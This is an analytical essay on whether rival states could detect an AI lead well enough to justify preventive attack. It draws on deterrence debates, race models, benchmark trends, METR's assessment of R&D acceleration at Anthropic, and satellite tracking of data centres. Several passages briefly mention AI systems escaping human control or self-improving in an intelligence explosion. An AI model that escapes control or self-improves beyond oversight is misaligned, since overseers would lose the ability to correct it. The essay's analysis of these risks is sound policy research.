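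Mazarr, one of the three, now thinks the danger is smaller than such language suggests. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he still doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. But he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and its benefits to take years to reach factories and armed forces. On this view, no single moment would give one state control over the other.

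The critics' objections are in tension. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, it is hard to say when anyone has crossed a line, but there is plenty of time to argue about it. A sudden leap should be easier to recognise but may leave no time to respond. MAIM is weakest if years of gradual automation lead into a rapid acceleration whose start nobody can date, which doesn't seem far-fetched.

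### What nuclear rivals could count

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which a state retaliates after an unmistakable event, a missile launch against it. Hendrycks and Khoja reject this comparison and say MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb, because the aim is to disrupt a weapon before it exists. That parallel fits a laggard better, but it doesn't fully answer Wildeford and Delaney's objection. They say in a footnote that for countries outside the recognised nuclear powers, building a bomb is itself the red line, and that this line is also clearer and more visible than some forms of AI development would be.

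Progress toward a nuclear bomb is easier to see than progress in AI because a bomb needs fissile material, which people can weigh. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as the rough amount needed for one bomb. If a state's plant can produce 5 kilograms of that uranium-235 a month, its rivals have about five months to act before it has enough for a bomb. A test explosion, if there is one, is another signal that is hard to miss.

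AI chips are the nearest equivalent, and Hendrycks and colleagues liken them to fissile material. The comparison holds in some ways, since chips are physical objects, advanced ones are very hard to make, and a frontier project needs a great many of them in a few large buildings. Abecassis accepts this, and would move the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips, or to their concentration in data centres, because rivals could monitor those. States would then be giving up advanced AI, and some of its benefits, well before it became dangerous.

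Counting a rival's chips reveals less than counting its uranium. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but nobody knows how many chips a superintelligence would take, and better algorithms keep reducing the number needed for any given result. Uranium fuel for an ordinary power station needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas a company can switch the same chips from serving customers to doing research without outsiders noticing. It can also test a new model in private. A state that steals a bomb design still has to obtain uranium, while one that steals a model already has most of what it needs, provided it has the chips to run it.

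It was also unclear when to attack a nuclear programme. In 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, wanted to stop Iran before it had enough medium-enriched uranium to be close to a bomb, while the Obama administration drew its line at the bomb itself. Both governments could read the same figures in inspection reports, but they disagreed about how far Iran could go before an attack was justified.

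Nuclear programmes may also become harder to watch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a future in which AI helps states to build bombs secretly faster than it helps others to catch them, which tempts more states to try. In its most extreme scenario, with no crash programme to improve detection, the risk of undetected proliferation over ten years reaches 76%, compared with about 16% if AI's effects are limited. These figures depend heavily on the scenarios, but they suggest that the nuclear standard of detection is not fixed.

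### What each side would accept as proof

The two camps disagree partly about what evidence should count. Abecassis wants a line that a state cannot get around and that outsiders can check. An unlicensed chip factory would meet that standard, but a spy's report of nearly autonomous research probably wouldn't. Arnold would accept a broader set of indicators with clear thresholds for action, but he doesn't explain how a foreign intelligence service would measure an unpublished algorithm.

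Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion would clearly justify disruption. They would also consider hostile intent confirmed if a rival refused transparency and hardened its AI projects despite repeated warnings. Spies can observe refusals and fortifications more easily than research, but this evidence is also easier to misread, because a state might fortify its data centres only because it expects an attack.

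Mazarr recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, so that no rival could hope to gain from striking first. He would also have it promise not to attack other countries' programmes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want a more resilient AI industry, whatever course AGI takes. Under such a policy, the United States would not have to prove that China is making a bid for dominance. But Chinese analysts who used Hendrycks and Khoja's test might take the hardened data centres as evidence of an American bid.

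## The case that knowing the gap makes a race more dangerous

A state that is behind but thinks it is keeping up has no reason to attack. Learning the truth may give it one, and might also lead it to take more risks with its own AI to catch up. On this view, some uncertainty may be worth keeping. MAIM's defenders and critics, by contrast, both treat poor visibility as a danger, and Kreps blames uncertainty for the dangers of the years before AGI.

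### When a preventive attack looks worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash built a framework for judging how likely AGI is to cause a preventive war. Jack Clark quotes its four variables in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well the available preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a rival that has grown strong enough to make them.

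The rule in the first section, under which an attack pays when p > c/L, can be extended to cover all four. Let a be the chance that an attack works, and h the chance that the leader would turn a decisive advantage against the laggard. If L is the laggard's loss in that event, an attack pays when

a × h × p × L > c.

Suppose the laggard estimates h and p at 0.5 each and a at 0.4. Their product is 0.1, so an attack is worthwhile only if the laggard would lose less than a tenth of L by attacking. If a spy then proves that the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage, p rises to 1 and the limit rises to a fifth of L. The laggard will now accept twice the loss, but the losses from a nuclear war would still be far above the limit.

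Burdette and Demelash judge war unlikely in absolute terms, perhaps partly because several conditions have to hold at once and certainty about the gap meets only one of them. In a passage that Clark quotes, they write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believed both that AGI was about to leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway.

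Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. A government that knew it was exactly two years behind could still do nothing if it thought two years made no difference. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds that slow adoption of AI would calm leaders because they would feel they had time to catch up, while AI that improved itself and quickly changed the military balance would alarm them. He also warns that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI may become help them prepare, but may also make them more willing to attack.

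There is a little evidence that beliefs work this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which RAND asked participants how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Bypassing them would speed up the decision and make it easier to act before the opportunity passed. But participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice, and an aggressive response need not mean an attack.

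Burdette and Demelash drew on three scenarios and judged that a state with an AGI monopoly is more likely to attack than a state that is behind. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, extends this judgement from war to preventive attacks in general. It seems plausible because a state that already has AGI no longer has to guess whether AGI is possible or what it can do, and may have used it to improve its weapons, while a laggard has to act on a forecast. If Burdette and Demelash are right, it is more dangerous for the leader to discover that its rival is about to catch up than for the laggard to discover how far behind it is, and a laggard that is about to catch up has good reason to hide its progress.

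### Overselling AGI

Better information might not keep the peace. Mueller writes in Kreps and colleagues that major wars are usually due in good part to clever leaders who made poor decisions despite having reasonably good information. He thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than the truth, and he advises a country leading the race to avoid overselling AGI's military and coercive potential if its rival feels insecure.

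He admits that the American government has little control over this, since companies and individuals have strong incentives to talk up AGI and attract investment. Rendall and colleagues make a similar complaint about claims that China is racing towards superintelligence. They say much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

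Playing AGI down may not work. Mueller warns that foreign audiences trust actions over words and can nearly always find actions that fit their suspicions. A government that called AGI overrated while rushing to build it would probably reassure nobody. Playing AGI down also corrects a mistake only if Fearon is right that AGI could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is wrong, it conceals a real threat, and a laggard that finds this out later will have less time to respond and more reason to distrust the leader.

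The effect of uncertainty itself is less clear. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of research on preventive action, not knowing what AGI will do may make the pressure to act especially strong, but it may also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is.

Which of these happens depends partly on the laggard's initial estimate of p. If a laggard attacks whenever its estimate is above 20%, one that starts at 10% will wait, but proof that the leader is close to its goal would make it attack. One that starts at 30% would attack unless it had proof that the leader was far from its goal. The claim that knowledge is dangerous therefore applies best to a laggard whose initial estimate is too low for it to attack.

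### Disbelief as a restraint

Rendall and colleagues suspect that most governments are complacent because they don't believe in superintelligence. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers who have no experience of anything like it will probably dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency may lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI, but it also makes them less likely to start a preventive war.

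States also have reasons besides disbelief not to attack. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with the other over activity that looks harmless. Cyberattacks might also fail to stop a rival's AI programme.

They don't think these restraints would always hold. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if it became clear that the rival's best AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of self-improvement. The race would also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

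Doubt that an intelligence explosion can happen probably makes a laggard less likely to attack, but any attack it did make could be more hurried and more violent. Its analysts may notice the signs of an explosion early and then spend months persuading a sceptical government, which adds to the detection lag. If the government stays sceptical for too long, it loses the chance to attack. If it changes its mind just before that deadline, it has little time left for negotiation or small-scale sabotage.

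It's hard to say how long governments will stay sceptical. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and note that in 2024 a commission reporting to Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI. But the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which a government convinced that AGI would decide everything would presumably not do. In Delaney's review, one premise of the case for deterrence is that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. Chinese leaders who believed this would no longer have the restraint that Rendall and colleagues describe.

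### Cutting corners in a close race

A government that takes superintelligence seriously can also respond by racing harder. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this temptation in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in their model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest performance wins and uses its AI. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and something between 0 and 1 if a rival does, with a lower payoff the greater the enmity between the teams. Every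 team gets 0 if there is a disaster.

"Racing to the Precipice" compares what happens when teams don't know any team's capability, even their own, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows everyone's. The paper concludes that the danger increases as the teams learn more, a result it describes as surprising.

Suppose two teams are racing, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and enmity is so great that a team gets nothing if its rival wins. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to only about 55%, because a small cut changes the result only when the teams are nearly level. The team's expected payoff would fall slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.495 (0.9 × 0.55).

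If each team knows only its own capability, it does best to set its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.2 sets its safety at 0.6, and if it wins there is a 40% chance of disaster. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the chance of disaster is 33%.

Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, and the weaker team's is 1.0. It could reach a performance of 1.0 by abandoning safety. The stronger team, at 1.2, has to perform at least that well to be sure of winning, which leaves it only 0.2 for safety. The chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%. If the weaker team's capability is only 0.3, the stronger team can keep a safety level of 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls to 10%.

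So knowing the gap makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. The average chance of disaster rises to 42%, because a lead of more than 1 adds no further safety and so cannot make up for the closest races. But the result depends on how widely capabilities vary. If they range only from 0 to 1, the average chances of disaster in the three cases are 50%, 67% and 67%. The whole increase then comes from a team knowing its own strength, and learning about its rival makes no difference on average.

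A small gap leads to recklessness, but a large and growing one makes a preventive attack more tempting. Proof that the leader is far ahead might therefore persuade both sides to stop cutting corners while giving the laggard a stronger reason to attack.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a healthy lead and spend part of it on safety, much as the stronger team does in the example. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not launch a preventive war first. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead this way, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would have the right goals.

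### When disclosure lowers the risk

In Armstrong's model the team with the higher performance always wins, so a tiny lead decides everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, generalise the model by adding luck. If two states have performances k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

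The race's decisiveness, m, determines how much a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leading state becomes certain to win, as in Armstrong's version.

A state gains more from cutting safety when decisiveness is higher. Suppose two equally capable states both set safety at 0.5, and again that each gets nothing if the other wins. Each then expects to get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.4 when m is 1, its chance of winning rises only to about 52% and it expects to get 0.21, so the cut leaves it worse off. When m is 10, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 73%, and it expects to get 0.29.

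Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety to win when they discover they are close. In a highly decisive race the second effect is stronger, so making everyone's capabilities public is more dangerous than leaving each state to know only its own. In less decisive races the first effect is stronger and public information is safer.

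The first atomic bomb illustrates the tension between safety and speed. Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist, feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but he and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test explosion. The American government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. The gap was wide, and knowing about it might have reduced the pressure, although Einstein was speaking with hindsight and only for himself.

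Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner, regardless of what the states know about each other. The loser could easily have such influence in an AI race, since a laggard's system might also escape control. They also cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap raises the risk between bitter rivals but lowers it between milder ones.

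Armstrong's model and its generalisation both leave out war and assume that states know how much danger they add by cutting safety. A government that dismissed loss of control over AI as science fiction might cut safety whatever it knew about its rival. The disbelief that discourages a state from attacking could also make it careless with its own systems.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when developers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. If AI advances mainly by enlarging systems that developers already understand, a close race is probably decisive, and disclosing how close it is could be dangerous. But if progress is that regular, a laggard may be able to estimate much of the gap from past results, and the leader would then gain less by keeping the gap secret.

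## Whether AI progress is regular enough to predict from outside

A laggard that cannot see the leader's best system may still be able to estimate it from older, public ones. Suppose AI ability rises by r points a year on some scale, a public model scores S, and the leader's hidden system is t years of progress further on. The laggard can then put the hidden system at about

S + rt.

If the leader's best public system scores 162, past results suggest that scores rise 14 points a year, and the leader's hidden system is half a year ahead of the public one, the laggard would estimate the hidden system's score at 169. If scores actually rise 20 points a year, the hidden system scores 172, and the error grows the further ahead that system is. Past results can give the laggard only the rate of improvement, so it still has to find out how long the leader holds its systems back.

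The formula is also limited because its scale measures average ability. A government deciding whether to attack wants to know when AI will be able to do some particular thing, such as break into a nuclear command system, and how much that would change a war. The government could be badly wrong about both even if average ability rose perfectly smoothly.

### A straight line with one bend

The best evidence that progress is regular comes from Epoch AI, which collects data on AI. Its Capabilities Index combines results from more than three dozen standard tests into a single score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen in a nearly straight line, at 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before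 answering.

To test the line, we can fit it only to the six record-setting reasoning models up to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. That line already rises by 14 points a year, and it reaches about 162 on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scored 162.5. All seven records set after GPT-5 are within 2.3 points of the line, or about two months of progress. This is a good result for such a simple forecast, although the test makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it uses scores that Epoch published in September 2026 and nobody had exactly those numbers a year earlier.

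An error of two months may be large for a laggard with little time to spare, and Epoch's own estimate of the uncertainty is wider. For 12 November 2026 the line gives 168.0, and the 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model runs from 164.5 to 174.1, which spans about eight months of progress. Part of the uncertainty is that tests don't measure a model's ability exactly. Fable 5's score alone has an interval more than six points wide. A laggard relying on the index would struggle to tell a four-month lead from a ten-month one.

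The rate of progress has also changed. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put it at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and used the old rate would have expected a score of about 146 by June 2026, but OpenAI's o3 passed that mark in April 2025, 14 months early. Epoch cautions that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, so it's hard to say how often the rate changes like this. Since it has changed once in a few years, it could plausibly change again within the period a lagging state is planning for.

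### When a particular ability arrives

Scores on individual tests can jump while the index rises gradually. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, with the hardest in its fourth tier. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026 and that Fable 5 scored 88%. The highest score on Epoch's index rose by about 9 points between November 2025 and Fable 5's release in June, slightly faster than usual.

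Scores improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, reports that the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in early September. The later figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software setup it uses to compare models on equal terms.

These leaps don't require any sudden change in the underlying ability. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with index score C solves a share of a test's problems equal to

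1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)/2)),

where D is the score at which models solve half of them. A model 4.4 points below D solves 10%, and one 4.4 points above it solves 90%. At 14 points a year, the best models cover that distance in seven and a half months.

Test scores give little warning of when the leap will come. In the same example, a model 12 points below D solves about 0.25% of the problems, and one 16 points below solves about 0.03%. A test of 100 problems could not distinguish them, although the first is ten months from solving half the problems and the second is nearly fourteen. An ability that matters in war, such as finding flaws in the software that runs a rival's air defences, might follow a similar curve, and the leader would presumably not publish the results.

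Specialists have also had trouble predicting when AI advances will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, judged in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A government's analysts are unlikely to do much better, and if they err in the same direction, the government will think it has more time than it does.

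Even if the state that is behind correctly predicted when its rival would gain a new AI ability, it could not infer from the date how much that ability would help in a war. Epoch has found that its index predicts benchmark results well, but those benchmarks don't measure the ability to win a war, and Epoch calls extending the trend forward a ["naive forecast"]. Delaney argues that it is far harder to predict the effects of an unprecedented technology than to follow its development by spying, so China might form an accurate picture of American AI and still fail to foresee the consequences.

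This strategic uncertainty may be larger than the statistical uncertainty. Suppose a government's advisers agree that the best system is at 168 and improving by 14 points a year, but some think a decisive advantage begins at 180 and others at 200. The first group will estimate that the action window closes in about 10 months and the second in about 27 months, and more data on the trend would not settle the disagreement.

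### What the doubling time does to the action window

A time horizon comes closer to describing what an AI system can do in practice. It is the length of task the system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year.

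In January 2026, METR (2026) used a new set of tasks to update its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. For models since 2024 alone, the estimate was 89 days. Some of this change came from revised estimates for models METR had already measured, which fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Analysts in a state that was behind would therefore have had to revise their view of past progress as well as their forecasts. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* interprets the new figures as roughly tenfold growth a year, but predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

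METR also has difficulty measuring the strongest models. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The page covers public models, and because METR has limited capacity, it publishes results for some models well after their release and for others not at all.

Suppose the best system has a 16-hour horizon, and the laggard believes its window to act will close when the horizon reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The leader's horizon must then grow 10.4-fold, which takes about 3.4 doublings. The table shows how long the leader would take to reach 167 hours from 16 hours, and from 32 hours, which METR's current tasks could not reliably rule out as the true starting point.

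| Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | From 32 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 17 months |

In the first section's example, a laggard facing a 4-month hidden lead attacked 13 months after the leader's breakthrough. If a 16-hour system is that breakthrough, the laggard attacks three months too late at the fastest rate, with two weeks to spare at the middle rate, and with 11 months to spare at the slowest. If the breakthrough is a 32-hour system, the laggard attacks in time only at the slowest rate.

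A government that assumes a doubling time of seven months when it is really 89 days will still be gathering evidence when its chance to attack ends. One that makes the opposite mistake may attack more than a year before it has to, losing time in which it might have caught up or negotiated. The doubling time also affects how much a hidden lead matters, because a system four months ahead has a horizon about 1.5 times as long if the doubling time is seven months and about 2.6 times as long if it is 89 days.

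Better tests might narrow the range, but models keep reaching near-perfect scores on them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the paper's 37 benchmarks, compared with only 4 for the earlier GPT-5.5, and the paper concludes that longer tasks are needed.

Safeguards also make models harder to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some test questions, so evaluators had to either count each refusal as a failure or let an older model answer. The older model answered roughly 8% of tasks in a broad index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models supplied about 4% of the output. Anthropic's safeguards concentrate on biology and cybersecurity, so public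 tests may understate its models' abilities most in fields that a military rival cares about.

### Whether a takeoff leaves time to notice

None of this would matter much if the decisive period were long enough. Delaney argues that a takeoff lasting months to years would give China time to respond, partly because the leader would still be scaling up automated research in the early stages. He also doubts that American companies could keep China from tracking their technical work. If he is right, the state behind could see a takeoff begin and wouldn't need to predict its date.

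Epoch's data allow a rough check of his view that a sudden jump, for example from a large algorithmic breakthrough, would be surprising. In June 2024 the record score was 130. Twelve weeks later OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, a gain that would have taken about a year at the ordinary models' pace. Since then, the largest step between records has been 6 points, or about five months of progress at the new pace. Public results since 2023 therefore include surprise jumps worth several months of progress, but none worth several years.

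The 2024 jump was easy to see because OpenAI sold the result. If outsiders had known only about ordinary models and extended that trend, their estimate after a year would have been about 12 points too low, equal to nearly two years of progress at the trend's rate. A company would give up a lot of revenue by keeping such an advance to itself for a year, but a government project might have priorities other than revenue.

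A state that is behind may also misread evidence it can see. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may have put its effort into other designs and be taken by surprise. Someone who thinks the technology is about to hit a limit has no reason to expect past progress to continue, however regular it has been.

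Hendrycks and Khoja give a further reason to distrust the trend line. Wildeford and Delaney had doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state with fully automated research could scale it up so much that it left its rivals behind, perhaps shortly after automation began. If so, a small and stable gap beforehand would be a poor guide to the later one. This is hard to reconcile with their assurance that a recursion would take long enough for rivals to stop it. Both claims could be true if "shortly" means six months or a year, but only a fairly narrow range of speeds fits both.

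### Research that speeds up out of sight

Automation could also change the rate of progress inside a laboratory before outsiders have any new models to test. In the autumn of 2026 METR looked for such a change at Anthropic, with access that no foreign analyst would normally have. Its staff spent 11 weeks there, saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

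METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times for this judgement. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the increase was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mostly as assistants to human researchers.

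Public evidence had looked less alarming. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, on Epoch's existing trend, although Anthropic's own index made this less clear. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and not a lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with an earlier model because METR included newer models that the company had not yet released.

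The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. They finished training between July and October. Anthropic soon released a variant of Model 3 as Claude Mythos 5.2. But Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, points out that METR's estimate refers to Model 4, so outsiders were still testing an older system.

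Even if the leader released every model immediately, a rival could not detect a change of pace at once. Suppose the top score on Epoch's index began to rise 1.9 times as fast, at about 27 points a year instead of 14. New models would pull away from the old trend line by about 13 points a year and take nearly six months to leave the 90% prediction interval. A run of scores all slightly above the line would raise suspicions earlier, but any delay in release would add to the wait.

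Outsiders can try to infer the speed of research from other figures a company discloses. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR applied several economic models to this figure. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The pace of progress also depends on how much computing power researchers have for experiments, so it can't be inferred from their output alone.

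Anthropic's staff gave even higher numbers. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort. A spy who stole the poll results would have obtained a figure six times METR's estimate for the company as a whole.

Published wording can mislead in the other direction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording wasn't false, but a reader could easily have taken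 it to mean a figure well below two.

In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of AI progress because most of the research happens within frontier laboratories. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish says that explaining what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. Because of the redactions, foreign governments learned METR's estimate but could check little of the reasoning behind it.

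Some experts did not predict the acceleration. According to Zvi, the METR team had not expected a substantial speedup, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had warned that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it. A trailing state that waits for full automation as its signal could miss much of the change.

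Inside access also didn't settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A separate assessment of the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A foreign government that adopted the same threshold as a red line would have to make that judgement with far less evidence.

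The acceleration may be smaller than it looks. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration could also increase, since METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding.

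Suppose a laggard expects the leader to need 12 months, at the old pace, to reach a decisive advantage. The leader would need about 9 months at 1.3 times that pace, about 6 months at 1.9 times, and 4 months at 3 times. The laggard in the first section's example takes 9 months to assess the evidence and prepare an attack. Even if the leader hid nothing, the laggard would barely be in time at 1.3 times the old pace, the bottom of METR's range, and would be almost three months late at 1.9 times.

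## What a leading AI programme shows and what it can hide

A laggard can't tell from past results how long the leader keeps its best systems to itself, so it has to look for signs of the leader's work. It can start with computing power (compute). In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that compute is detectable and quantifiable, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are intangible. An outsider can therefore measure a programme's equipment much better than what its researchers do with it.

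### Chips, buildings and money

Chip purchases limit how much a programme can compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres assumes that chips go into service about three months after their sale, so sales figures that are published promptly give a little advance warning of added computing power.

Illegal purchases are much harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and the rest of the estimate is inferred. Trade records contain another possible sign of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025,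 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch published the comparison in September 2026, more than eight months after the last of those shipments.

Even a perfect count of the chips inside a country would miss those that its companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented capacity, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That range could easily leave an analyst unsure whether China had enough chips for a particular project.

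Data centres give earlier warning because they take months to build and satellites can photograph the construction. Epoch's analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and infer how much power the computers inside can draw. Then they compare the result with permits and company statements. Private groups can do this work as well as governments, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the firm SemiAnalysis sells satellite-based estimates to companies.

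SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing to the end of February 2025 and the first working cluster of chips to October, less than eight months later. By mid-June 2026 the site could power about 946 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, more than the roughly 800 MW San Diego uses on average, and Epoch's figure was the same in September. The size SpaceX's share prospectus gives for the first cluster is consistent with the cooling capacity visible in images of the site.

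Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, went up more slowly. Workers began clearing land in October 2023. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI judges that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because satellite images show the coloured smears that spinning fans leave. Another building was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch expects it to open in February 2028. A rival watching the site would have about 18 months' notice of the extra capacity.

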